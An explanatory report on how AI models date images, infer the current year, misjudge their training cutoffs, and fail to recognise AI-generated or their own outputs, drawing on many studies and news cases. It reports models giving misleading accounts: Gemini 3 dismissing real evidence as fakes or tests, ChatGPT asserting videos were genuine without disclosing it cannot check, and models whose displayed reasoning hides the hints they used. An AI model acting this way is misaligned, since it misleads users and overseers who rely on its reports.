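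Their test used 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, with 500 from each half-century between 1401 and 2000. They trained a separate program to predict the year from image vectors produced by several existing models, along with a range that should contain the true date 80 per cent of the time. On 600 works held back for testing, vectors from three models trained on both images and text gave mean errors of 66 to 71 years. Vectors from two image-only models gave 87 and 102 years, and a guess that ignored the picture was off by 144.

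One of the models dated fifteenth-century works 87 years too late on average and twentieth-century works 69 years too early. A program trained to keep its errors small will guess near the middle of the range when it is unsure, so it can date early works too late and late works too early even without any bias in collecting. Schneider and Bell acknowledge that their training method may strengthen this effect and say their experiments do not identify causes.

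One of Schneider and Bell's examples is a drawing by de Coxie, *Design for the Front of a Pulpit*, which the catalogue dates to 1961. Its religious subject matter and ornament come from a much earlier period, and the program dated it far too early. Schneider and Bell suggest that the program dated the style rather than the drawing. However, an error in the catalogue could produce the same discrepancy, and they do not treat Wikidata's dates as certain. They also found that the program often seemed to place non-Western works on a European timeline, but they chose these examples by hand and can't say how common the problem is.

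### Gaps in the tests

None of these researchers set out to test AI-generated pictures. If someone added the picnic snapshot to a benchmark, the answer "1974" would be either correct or 52 years off, depending on whether the label gave the period shown or the date of generation. The existing scores therefore don't measure how well a model would notice that a picture is much newer than it looks.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about how models date pictures of recent events. Zhou and colleagues include 121 photographs from 2022 to 2025, among them pictures of the iPhone 17, which went on sale months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they average the results for these photographs with results for older ones, and do not separate pictures from before each model's training cutoff from those after it. A model that has seen no photographs from a given year has little visual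 basis for choosing it, and whether it counts that year as a possible answer at all may depend on which year it treats as the present.

Finally, the researchers tested models, not complete chatbots. Many of the pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, where a reverse image search could find the original page and its date, so a chatbot with that tool might score far higher. Zhou and colleagues tried a limited form of search with three open models. Each model described the picture, and software searched Wikipedia and similar sites for matching words. On the year task, two models improved by less than two percentage points and the third got slightly worse. The researchers take this as evidence that their benchmark requires more than recalling public facts. A simpler explanation is that a description in words is a poor way to find a particular photograph, as the Tow Center's test also found. The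 models may still have been recalling facts from training when they got the year right.

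## Measurements of which year a model takes it to be

To date a recent photograph correctly, a model has to treat the current year as a possible answer. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before Google released it, the model kept denying that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it kept giving the year as 2024.

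*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces a post in which Karpathy describes the session. He gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were all fakes he had made with AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated. When he gave it Google image search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI. He later realised he had left the search tool off. With search on, the model looked up current pages and accepted the date.

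Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the error to training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection. Karpathy thinks he may have had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt gave a date in 2024, the model was partly following its instructions.

An out-of-date prompt can't explain similar reports from after the release. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's displayed reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". The edits gave no hint of this. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a blog post, gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 reasoned that real search results were simulated and that the date in its prompt was further evidence of a test. Its final answers were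 nearly always reasonable. Blair suspects that Google trained the model too heavily on test-like tasks. If so, other models with equally old training data might not behave this way.

A model shown a picture from after its training cutoff may match it to an older event and give that event's date, as Grok seems to have done with the Gaza photographs. It may also call the picture fake because the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. Grok made both errors when it dated the Tehran video to 2017 and described the Persian road signs as edits.

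### Inferring the year from verb tense

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year a model takes to be the present without asking it. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probability of each possible next word. A writer would usually continue with "was" or "were" if the year is past, and "will" if it is still to come.

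The researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were", and separately those of "is", "are" and "will". They repeated this for a long run of years and took the first year in which the second total was larger as the model's tense-based year. To use invented numbers, if a model gives the past forms 60 per cent and the other forms 35 per cent for 2022, then 40 and 55 per cent for 2023, its tense-based year is 2023.

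The test covered 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The tense-based year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts dated documents, was off by 2.71 years. The tense-based year was one or two years early for eight of the models, exact for four, and a year late for one. The 13 models have only five different cutoffs, all from 2020 to 2023, so the result may not hold as closely for newer models.

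The tense-based year appears to come from how often the training text pairs each year with each tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked this with OLMo 2, an open model with published training text. OLMo 2 was trained first on a large general collection and then on a smaller, selected one. Counts of phrases of the form "In 2022 there was" implied a present year of 2020 for the first stage's text and 2024 for the second's. Between the stages, the tense-based year moved from 2022 to 2024 for the larger of two OLMo 2 models and from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller.

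### Asking for the year directly

The second task was to give the current year in response to ten differently worded questions. Before OLMo 2 was trained on example conversations, its answers were scattered. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After that training, it answered 2023 to all ten questions.

To find out why the smaller model answered 2023, the researchers retrained it on altered conversations. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which took out all the years, the model answered 2021 to nine of the ten wordings and gave no year for the other. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, and the dates in the conversations largely determined which year the model gave.

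Operators usually correct a model's year by stating the date in the system prompt. The researchers tested this with the line "The current year is" followed by each of 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model trained with such a line gave the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time when declaring the year, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7 per cent of cases. When the prompt stated 1988, the model gave the year as 1988 but used verb tenses as if it were 2022.

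These two figures come from one model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Results for larger models varied widely, as the table shows.

| Model | Declared year matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

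The wide range of years also makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because most of the 351 years are decades away from any model's cutoff, and people usually use a chatbot within a year or two of its cutoff. The small OLMo 2 model matched the prompt's year on both tasks when that year was 2029, but its tense-based year was 2024 when the prompt gave 2041.

### Evidence against a single stored "now"

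If a model used one stored value for the present year in both tasks, changing that value should change both answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by editing the small model's parameters. One kind of edit altered its associations between years and verb tenses. This brought the tense-based year within six years of each of eight targets, from 1988 to 2223, but the declared year was still 2022 or 2023. Another kind of edit changed the declared year to exactly the target year but left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023.

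They also looked for the two answers inside the larger OLMo 2 model. The model's vector for the last part of a year has a component that affects the tense of the next verb. When they replaced this component with the one from a sentence about a different year, the tense changed to fit the new year. They concluded that the model looks up the tense much as it looks up a fact about a person or a city.

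They found no equivalent for the direct question. When they disabled parts of the network one after another, the answers to differently worded prompts, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", depended on different parts. They concluded that models have no consistent notion of the current year because the two answers come from different stages of training, depend on different parts of the network, and change separately.

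The tense task may measure something narrower than a sense of the present. The researchers also tried 29 phrases that named an event but not its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The past tense was still the more likely continuation, even for events after the models' cutoffs, including the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Verb tense seems to depend on the digits of the year, and a model that recognises an event in a picture may not use this association.

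### Three different cutoffs for one model

A user might ask a model for its training cutoff to find out whether it could have learned about an event. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the cutoff a model states with the one its developer publishes and one they measured themselves.

The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. After checking the drafts by hand, they kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and used a statistical method to find where the average changed abruptly. A sharp fall suggests that the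 training data ends or becomes thinner there.

Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's own answer was April 2024. Its scores averaged 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The second drop is close to Anthropic's date, so the model's answer was about eight months too early.

The date of Claude's first fall, in February 2023, is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained it. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the fall marks the end of an initial phase of training, but their results show a fall on 19 or 26 February 2023 for at least ten other models from eight other companies. These companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used a common source of web text that contains less material from then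 on.

Models tend to give a training cutoff that is too early. Of the 23 models whose developers publish a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and six gave the same date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, but OpenAI's published date is July 2024. September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may have repeated a date from training text about that older model.

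If a chatbot relied on a stated cutoff of 2021, it might treat a photograph from 2023 as beyond its knowledge, or as suspicious, even though its training data covered the event. Pęzik and colleagues did not test this.

### Claims to know and correct answers

Asking a model about particular facts is more precise than asking for its training cutoff, but the answers aren't much more dependable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in financial forecasting, where models are tested on past data. A model that already knows last year's share prices can appear to predict them, so testers need to know what it remembers.

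The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. They first asked each model to choose the right value from a short list. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew the answer and once with a statement that it was guessing.

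The test of knowledge used 1,340 of the facts and left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 scored 76 per cent on these, and guessing would have scored about 27 per cent. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set of 2,226 facts, but comparing that with its score exaggerates the difference. The published results imply that it claimed to know about 45 per cent of the 1,340 facts.

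GPT-5 was right more often about facts it claimed to know (95 per cent) than about facts it said it didn't know (61 per cent). When asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it chose the statement that it did not know, then correctly "guessed" $55.51.

Part of this gap may come from the wording of the options. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 5 per cent of the prices. Recognising a price in a list of four is easier than recalling it to the cent, so a model that can pick the right price could still fairly answer "I do not know this value". For interest rate decisions, which had only three possible outcomes, the models' claims were much closer to their accuracy.

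Some models also claimed to know facts from periods in which they did no better than chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell to about chance after the middle of 2021, but it often claimed to know figures up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Pęzik and colleagues used news questions and placed the same model's last drop in performance in September 2023. A model's measured cutoff thus depends on the kind of fact tested, and may be later for news than for monthly statistics.

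Qian and colleagues then told the models to assume that the date was just before the figure became known. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge more often, also with no real change in accuracy. Like the Stanford experiments, this suggests that a date in the prompt can change a model's statements about time much more than it changes other behaviour that depends on training.

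### Chatbots that denied the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity called Maduro the president "as of late 2025" and suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. The version of ChatGPT Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024.

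CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes Wired's view that such errors are expected because a model can't learn about events after its cutoff. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows replies, so chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources.

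The Tow Center is right that an old cutoff doesn't make the error inevitable, but the cutoff does explain which wrong answer the chatbots gave. Without a search, ChatGPT had only its training data, in which Maduro was president. The comparison is limited because more news pages were online by 5 January and the article shows only one repeat of the question.

Wired asked its question in text, but a user who uploaded a photograph of Maduro in custody might have got a similar answer. If the chatbot recognised him and didn't search, it could have called the photograph fake, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's images, or accepted it as real but assumed it showed an earlier event.

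### Pictures from after the cutoff

The experiments on verb tense, news questions and financial facts all used text. Applying their results to image dates is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a vision-language model writes its answer with the same network whether or not the question includes a picture. A model whose training leads it to treat 2024 as the present may well date a street scene with no clear clues to 2023 or 2024. But a model can give a date after its cutoff when something in the context suggests one, as when ChatGPT and several Gemini models dated the London march of 2025 to May 2026.

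Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*. Their test set has 3,000 questions about 1,500 pictures from news articles, YouTube videos and scientific papers published between April 2024 and early May 2025. They kept only questions that a person with a web browser and reverse image search could answer within ten minutes.

The harder half of the questions requires a model to connect the picture with facts from the story behind it. Some of these questions ask about time, and the table shows the results for those about news pictures.

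| Model | Search | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text only | 3.8% |
| o3 | Built-in image search | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Images and text | Probably 15.5% |

Fu and colleagues print 30.9 per cent for time questions, but the numbers in that row seem to be in the wrong columns, and the correct figure is probably 15.5 per cent. Judging from the other rows, there were about 130 questions about time and 68 about organisations. The printed row fits the question counts, and its own average, only if 15.5 per cent belongs to time and 30.9 per cent to organisations. Either figure is far above the 3.8 per cent that GPT-4.1 scored without search, though text search alone didn't help.

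Without search, the three models answered only about three to five of the 130 time questions correctly. Their scores are so low partly because Fu and colleagues removed any question that at least half of a group of four models, including these three, could answer. All of the models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better with a good image search.

The test can't show how much of the failure comes from the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in January 2025, so some of the pictures are older than the cutoffs. Fu and colleagues did not include a matching set of older pictures. Some questions about time may ask for a date in the story rather than when the picture was taken. The scores also don't separate answers that were too early from answers that called the picture fake.

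A better test would use similar photographs from before and after a model's cutoff, with search turned off, and ask when each one was taken, both with and without today's date in the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues already have suitable photographs. If the model dated the newer photographs too early, and stating today's date made its guesses later, its assumption about the present year would be part of the cause. If stating today's date made no difference, the model more likely had never learned what the newer events, products and people looked like.

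## Tests of whether AI systems recognise their own outputs

If a chatbot could recognise the picnic snapshot as one it had generated that morning, it would have no reason to date the picture to 1974. But a picture can count as a chatbot's own because another product from the same company made it, because the same model made it in a different chat, or because the chatbot made it earlier in the same conversation.

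The chatbot has different evidence in each case. A company can add a check for its own watermark to all its products, whichever model writes the answer. Without such a check, a model would have to recognise something about its own style. Within a single conversation, the history may show that the chatbot made the picture, so the model can answer correctly without recognising anything. Most press reports about chatbots missing "their own" fakes concern pictures from the same company.

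### Fabricated pictures from Google's tools

In late 2025, many Filipinos were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker whom prosecutors had charged in a corruption case over flood-control projects. A picture that seemed to show him in Portugal drew more than a million views. When people asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, whether the picture was real, it said yes. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that AFP traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, and added a label once he saw how widely people were sharing it.

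AFP's findings don't show that the chatbot "had generated the image itself", although the article opens by saying so. Nano Banana made the picture and AI Mode judged it. Google runs both, but they may use different models, and AI Mode would have had no record of the developer's session. Google did not announce a watermark check for Search until May 2026, so AI Mode probably had only the picture and some web pages as evidence.

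In AFP's other case, social media users shared a fabricated picture of men marching with flags and torches during deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP's analysis found that Gemini had generated the picture, but Gemini identified it as a genuine picture of the protest. The same model may have made and judged the picture, but this isn't certain because Gemini is the name of both a product and a family of models. Microsoft's Copilot also called the picture genuine, which suggests that the mistake had little to do with which system made it. A torchlit march was plausible because real protests were under way.

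### NewsGuard's test with Sora videos

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a larger test by NewsGuard. Its analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos that illustrated false claims. They uploaded the videos to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each one. Each chatbot answered 40 questions about versions with Sora's visible watermark, a small logo that moves around the frame, and 40 about versions without it. NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot treated the video as real or declined to judge.

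| Chatbot | Failures without visible watermark | Failures with visible watermark | Tests in which it disclosed that it can't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10% |

Without the logo, ChatGPT and Gemini accepted a video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, and said that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. All three chatbots accepted a video of an airline employee removing a passenger from a plane over a "Make America Great Again" hat. When the logo was present, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence that the video was AI-generated. Reading a logo is different from recognising a video, though, and chatbots can misinterpret the logo. Grok described one marked video as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

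ChatGPT was the only chatbot in the test made by OpenAI, which also made Sora. It gave three correct answers about the unmarked videos, compared with nine for Gemini and two for Grok, so there is no sign that it had an advantage on OpenAI's videos. A full test would also need videos from Google and xAI, to show whether each chatbot does better on its own company's videos than on others. The test also included no real videos, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have had a perfect score, and the Tow Center found that chatbots do label real photographs as fake.

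NewsGuard did not specify the model versions. The Decoder presumes they were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, all fairly recent at the time.

OpenAI did not dispute the result. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't tell whether AI made a piece of content. He did not explain why ChatGPT rarely tells users this. When NewsGuard asked about a Sora video claiming that new British phones come with a digital ID preinstalled, ChatGPT answered that it "does not appear to be AI-generated". A user would assume from this answer that ChatGPT had some way to check.

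Gemini did much better with five pictures from Google's own Nano Banana Pro, identifying all of them as AI-generated even without their visible marks. This was probably due to Gemini's SynthID check, which Google's spokesperson Elijah Lawal credited, rather than to the model recognising its own style. Lawal said that the company had announced such checks only for content from Google AI. Five pictures is also a very small sample. A check that worked only 55 per cent of the time would get all five right in about one in 20 such tests.

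### What OpenAI has offered since

OpenAI now offers a way to check whether an image came from OpenAI, but the check is separate from ChatGPT's replies. The public image checker opened in May 2026, and on 31 July OpenAI extended it to audio and let developers run it from their own programs. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the result for an image with intact Content Credentials can include the model that generated it and the time of generation to the second. The watermark result has fields for the same two details, but they can be empty. Neither result would show whether an image came from a particular conversation because, as OpenAI states on its help page, the signals contain no details about the user or the prompt.

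The checker doesn't accept video, and OpenAI has discontinued Sora, so it wouldn't help with NewsGuard's 20 videos. It may also miss pictures that developers made with some of OpenAI's older image models, which don't add the marks. OpenAI's documentation describes a website and a service for developers, but doesn't mention ChatGPT checking pictures that users upload. If a user asks ChatGPT "did you make this?", it may still answer without checking the picture's provenance.

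### What specialised detectors can find

A chatbot can miss an AI-generated picture even when the pixels contain good evidence. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran seven specialised detectors on images from GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used for pictures in spring 2025. Such detectors learn from large collections of real and generated images to classify a new picture as one or the other. The best was right 99.6 per cent of the time, the second best 94.75 per cent, and the other five between 74 and 88 per cent.

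The paper's text reports better results than its table. Yan and colleagues write that most of the detectors exceeded 95 per cent, but in the table only one did. They also report 99 per cent for the NPR detector in the text and 78 per cent in the table. The generated pictures came from simple requests, such as a banana or two clocks, while the real photographs came from another collection. A detector could therefore have scored higher by picking up differences in subject or file format that have nothing to do with AI. The results still suggest that GPT-4o's images contain usable traces, but not that every available detector will find them.

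Yan and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a final step that enlarges and sharpens the picture. When they gave GPT-4o a blurry image and asked for it back unchanged, it returned a sharper one. They also noticed that GPT-4o favoured yellow, orange and warm lighting unless the prompt prevented it. In a picture like the picnic snapshot, that colour cast could help identify the generator, but a viewer could just as easily take it for faded film.

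These detectors can't be compared directly with ChatGPT in NewsGuard's test, because one test used still images and the other used videos. *ThinkFake* (2025) tested general models and a specialised one on the same task, distinguishing real images from AI-generated ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3 failed. The specialised model is also a vision-language model and has far fewer parameters, but it did better because its developers had trained it for detection.

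ThinkFake shows that a model similar to those behind chatbots can learn to distinguish a resemblance from reality. Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Center, a non-profit group, told AFP that AI models are "programmed only to mimic well" and can't ascertain whether a resemblance is distinguishable from reality. That may be true of many chatbots, but it seems too strong as a claim about AI models in general. Alon Yamin told AFP that the chatbots' models lack specialised visual understanding. His explanation fits the evidence better, though he has a commercial interest in it because his company, Copyleaks, sells AI detection.

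General models have also improved. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance on 50 photographs of faces and 350 generated ones, 50 from each of seven image generators. In one experiment, the model saw a real face and a generated face together and had to tell which was which. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.5 per cent and reached 97.9 per cent against some generators. This task is easier than NewsGuard's because the model can rely on exactly one of the two pictures being fake.

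Salamon and colleagues also tested Gemini on Google's own images. Its accuracy was 10 per cent lower on images with an invisible SynthID watermark than on a comparison group without one. If the model could read the watermark from the pixels, it should have done better on the marked images. The result suggests that Gemini can use SynthID only when its software calls the separate detector. Salamon and colleagues suggest that the watermark may hide some of the visible flaws the model looks for, but the two groups of images may also have differed in other ways.

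All of these tests check whether a model can tell real images from AI-generated ones. A model could correctly label its own pictures as AI-generated because they contain obvious mistakes, without recognising them as its own.

### Ten models and their own texts

Most tests of whether a model can recognise its own work use text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had each of ten models write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts were for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, without any record of which model had written them.

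In one task, each model had to say whether it had written a given text. Since each model had written one text in ten, always answering "no" would score 90 per cent. The models averaged 82 per cent on the short texts and 72 per cent on the long ones, and none scored above 90 per cent on either.

DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said they had written a text, even when they had. GLM claimed nearly half of the texts. The lowest score, 11.4 per cent on the long texts, must belong to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that mostly answered "yes". To score that low, it had to claim at least 786 of the 900 texts that other models had written. Its errors could account for much of the drop in the average score between short and long texts, so the drop is weak evidence that length makes recognition harder in general.

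The other task was to choose the author from a list of all ten models. The models were right about 10–11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. They attributed 94 per cent of the short texts and 97.7 per cent of the long ones to a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one.

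GPT-4.1 named itself as the author every time, so at each length it was right about all 100 of its own texts and wrong about the other 900. A test that used only its own texts would have given it a perfect score. Similarly, when someone uploads a picture and asks a chatbot whether it made the picture, a yes is informative only if the chatbot would usually say no to pictures it didn't make.

The models' displayed reasoning suggests some reasons for their answers, though it may not accurately record how they reached them. In one example, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another, it ruled itself out because "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet". It was probably wrong about the present date because its training data ended before OpenAI released it. Bai and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5 reasoned in these ways, but it almost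 never identified a text as its own.

Other examples suggest that the models judged quality instead of authorship. They tended to attribute good writing to GPT and Claude, which they treated as the leading families. Telling the models that one of the ten had written the text did not change the main results. Most of them also knew which family they belonged to, so confusion about their own names can't explain all the failures.

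The test may be somewhat too strict about models from the same company. Three of the ten models come from OpenAI, and attributing a GPT-4.1 text to GPT-4.1 mini counted as an error. But if guessing the right model family had counted as a success, a model biased towards guessing GPT and Claude would have had many successes without recognising the text.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, found that some models could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models, and that further training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues, also in 2024, found no consistent self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises both studies, the models in Davidson's tests chose the answer they judged best, whoever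 had written it. Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive Surgery* that models are better at picking their own text from a pair than at answering yes or no about a single text. In a hypothetical case, a model might give a 30 per cent probability that it wrote its own text and a 25 per cent probability that it wrote someone else's. It would choose correctly from the pair, but answer "no" to each text on its own. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it made a picture is asking the harder, yes-or-no question.

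A model can pick its own text from a pair without recognising it, though. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng also found that models which were better at recognising their own texts tended to prefer them. A model that prefers its own style and picks whichever text it rates higher will often pick its own, and would then pass a self-recognition test. Davidson's models failed such a test because they also picked the text they rated higher.

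*Cognitive Surgery* also tests whether the models hold information that they don't use in their answers. On single texts, three small open models had average accuracies between 39 and 49 per cent, worse than guessing. The researchers took the vector that each model computes at the end of a text, just before it chooses a word. They used labelled examples to find which directions in these vectors are typical of the model's own writing and which are typical of other authors'. For each new text, they measured which set of directions its vector matched more closely, then adjusted the vector to push the model towards the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to 83, 66 and 88 per cent for the three models.

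The researchers describe this as awakening a "territorial awareness" in the models. That description is generous, because the vectors contain information about style, and the researchers' labels, not the model, identified one style as the model's own. The vectors differed between the model's own texts and other texts, but they also differed between human texts and ChatGPT's. The results also varied widely between comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen model reached 99.5 per cent when the other texts came from people, but only 66 per cent when they came from Llama, Meta's open model.

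*Cognitive Surgery* describes an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), who found a direction in a Llama model's internal state related to self-recognition. Shifting the state one way along this direction made the model claim it had written a text, and shifting it the other way made the model deny it, whether or not it had written the text.

Software outside the model can be more dependable. Since October 2026, OpenAI has added an invisible watermark to the text that ChatGPT writes for users in the European Union. A secret key slightly changes which words the model is likely to choose at each step, and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern. OpenAI reports that, when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the detector finds 42 per cent of marked texts in Romanian and 69 per cent in Spanish if the signal has not been strengthened. It therefore misses many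 marked texts, but a positive result is much stronger evidence than a yes from most of the models in *Know Thyself?*. Only approved organisations can use the detector.

### Recognising a style in pictures

No published test seems to have put the question from *Know Thyself?* to a model that both generates and interprets images. Such a test would show the model its own pictures, other generators' pictures of the same subjects and real photographs, with no conversation history or watermark tool. The model would have recognised its own pictures only if it said it had made them more often than it said so of the other generators' pictures. If it said it had made 80 per cent of each, it would have recognised AI images in general.

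Many chatbots would have further difficulty recognising their own pictures, because the language model writes only a description and another model draws the picture. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, tested how much of the language model's style carries over into the picture. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images. A small language model trained for the purpose identified which of the three had written a description 99.7 per cent of the time. Each model's descriptions had distinctive features, such as frequent mentions of lighting in Claude's and of camera angle in Gemini's.

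The researchers then gave the descriptions to a single image generator and trained another classifier to identify from each picture which chatbot had written the description. It was right 50 per cent of the time at best, against 33 per cent for guessing. Differences between the descriptions in detail, colour, texture and layout often did not carry over to the pictures. The picnic snapshot would therefore show little of the style of the chatbot that wrote the request. Any stronger trace would more likely come from the image generator, which may have made pictures for many other chatbots.

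A better classifier might score higher than this one. But Tao and colleagues got similar results with a different classifier, which makes it less likely that the method was the problem.

### When the record and the picture differ

What a chatbot can use within one conversation depends on what the product keeps. When Yan and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, ChatGPT could keep editing a picture over several turns, but with Gemini they had to upload the previous picture again each time.

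A Gemini 3 user filed a bug report about the model misdescribing its own image, possibly because the conversation history held the wrong prompt. The user asked Gemini to generate an image on any topic, and it produced a picture of a goose. When asked to describe the picture from the prompt it had sent to the image generator, Gemini described glowing mushrooms. According to the user, Gemini drafts several prompts, sends one to the generator and stores a different one in the conversation history. The report says the mismatch happened often with open-ended requests and less often with detailed ones.

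This is a single unconfirmed report, and the user could not see which prompt Gemini's software had sent. The chat history may have contained no prompt, in which case Gemini may have made up the mushrooms. Regenerating the reply many times from the same point in the chat could test this. Gemini should describe mushrooms nearly every time if it was reading a stored prompt, whereas the subject should vary if it was inventing one.

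If the user is right, Gemini based its answer on a record of the request, not on the picture it had produced or any memory of making it. The same would be true when the stored prompt matches the picture, so a chatbot that accurately describes a picture from earlier in the chat hasn't shown that it remembers making it. The mismatch separates the two explanations, much as reversing the order of the files did in Lead Stories' experiment.

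The user worked around this by downloading the goose image and uploading it again, so that Gemini would process the actual picture. This should produce a better description, but the conversation would then record the goose as an image from the user. Researchers have to change the record deliberately to find out whether a model has any access to its earlier processing beyond what the record contains. They have done this with text by inserting a prefill and asking the model whether it meant to write it.

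## Laboratory experiments on introspection

A chatbot's reply to a question about a picture can contain three kinds of claim. "This photo is from 2018" is about the world, and a copy from before 2018 can prove it wrong. "I made this image yesterday" is about what the chatbot did, and the company could check it in its logs. "I meant to say that" is about the model's state when it produced its words. Only this last claim calls for introspection, because its truth depends on the computation inside the model and can't be checked in an ordinary log.

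A claim about the record can sound introspective. Copilot's invented list of checks seemed to describe its own reasoning, but anyone with a log of its tool calls could have tested the list. A model might also guess from a picture's style that it made the picture, but even if it were right, it would be relying only on evidence that an outsider also has.

A chatbot that answers "2018, judging by the cars" is making a claim about the photograph and a claim about how it reached the date. It can be right about the date but wrong about how it got there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their displayed reasoning acknowledged this in only a minority of cases. A chatbot asked "is this picture from 2014" could likewise cite the scenery as the reason for a date it took from the question.

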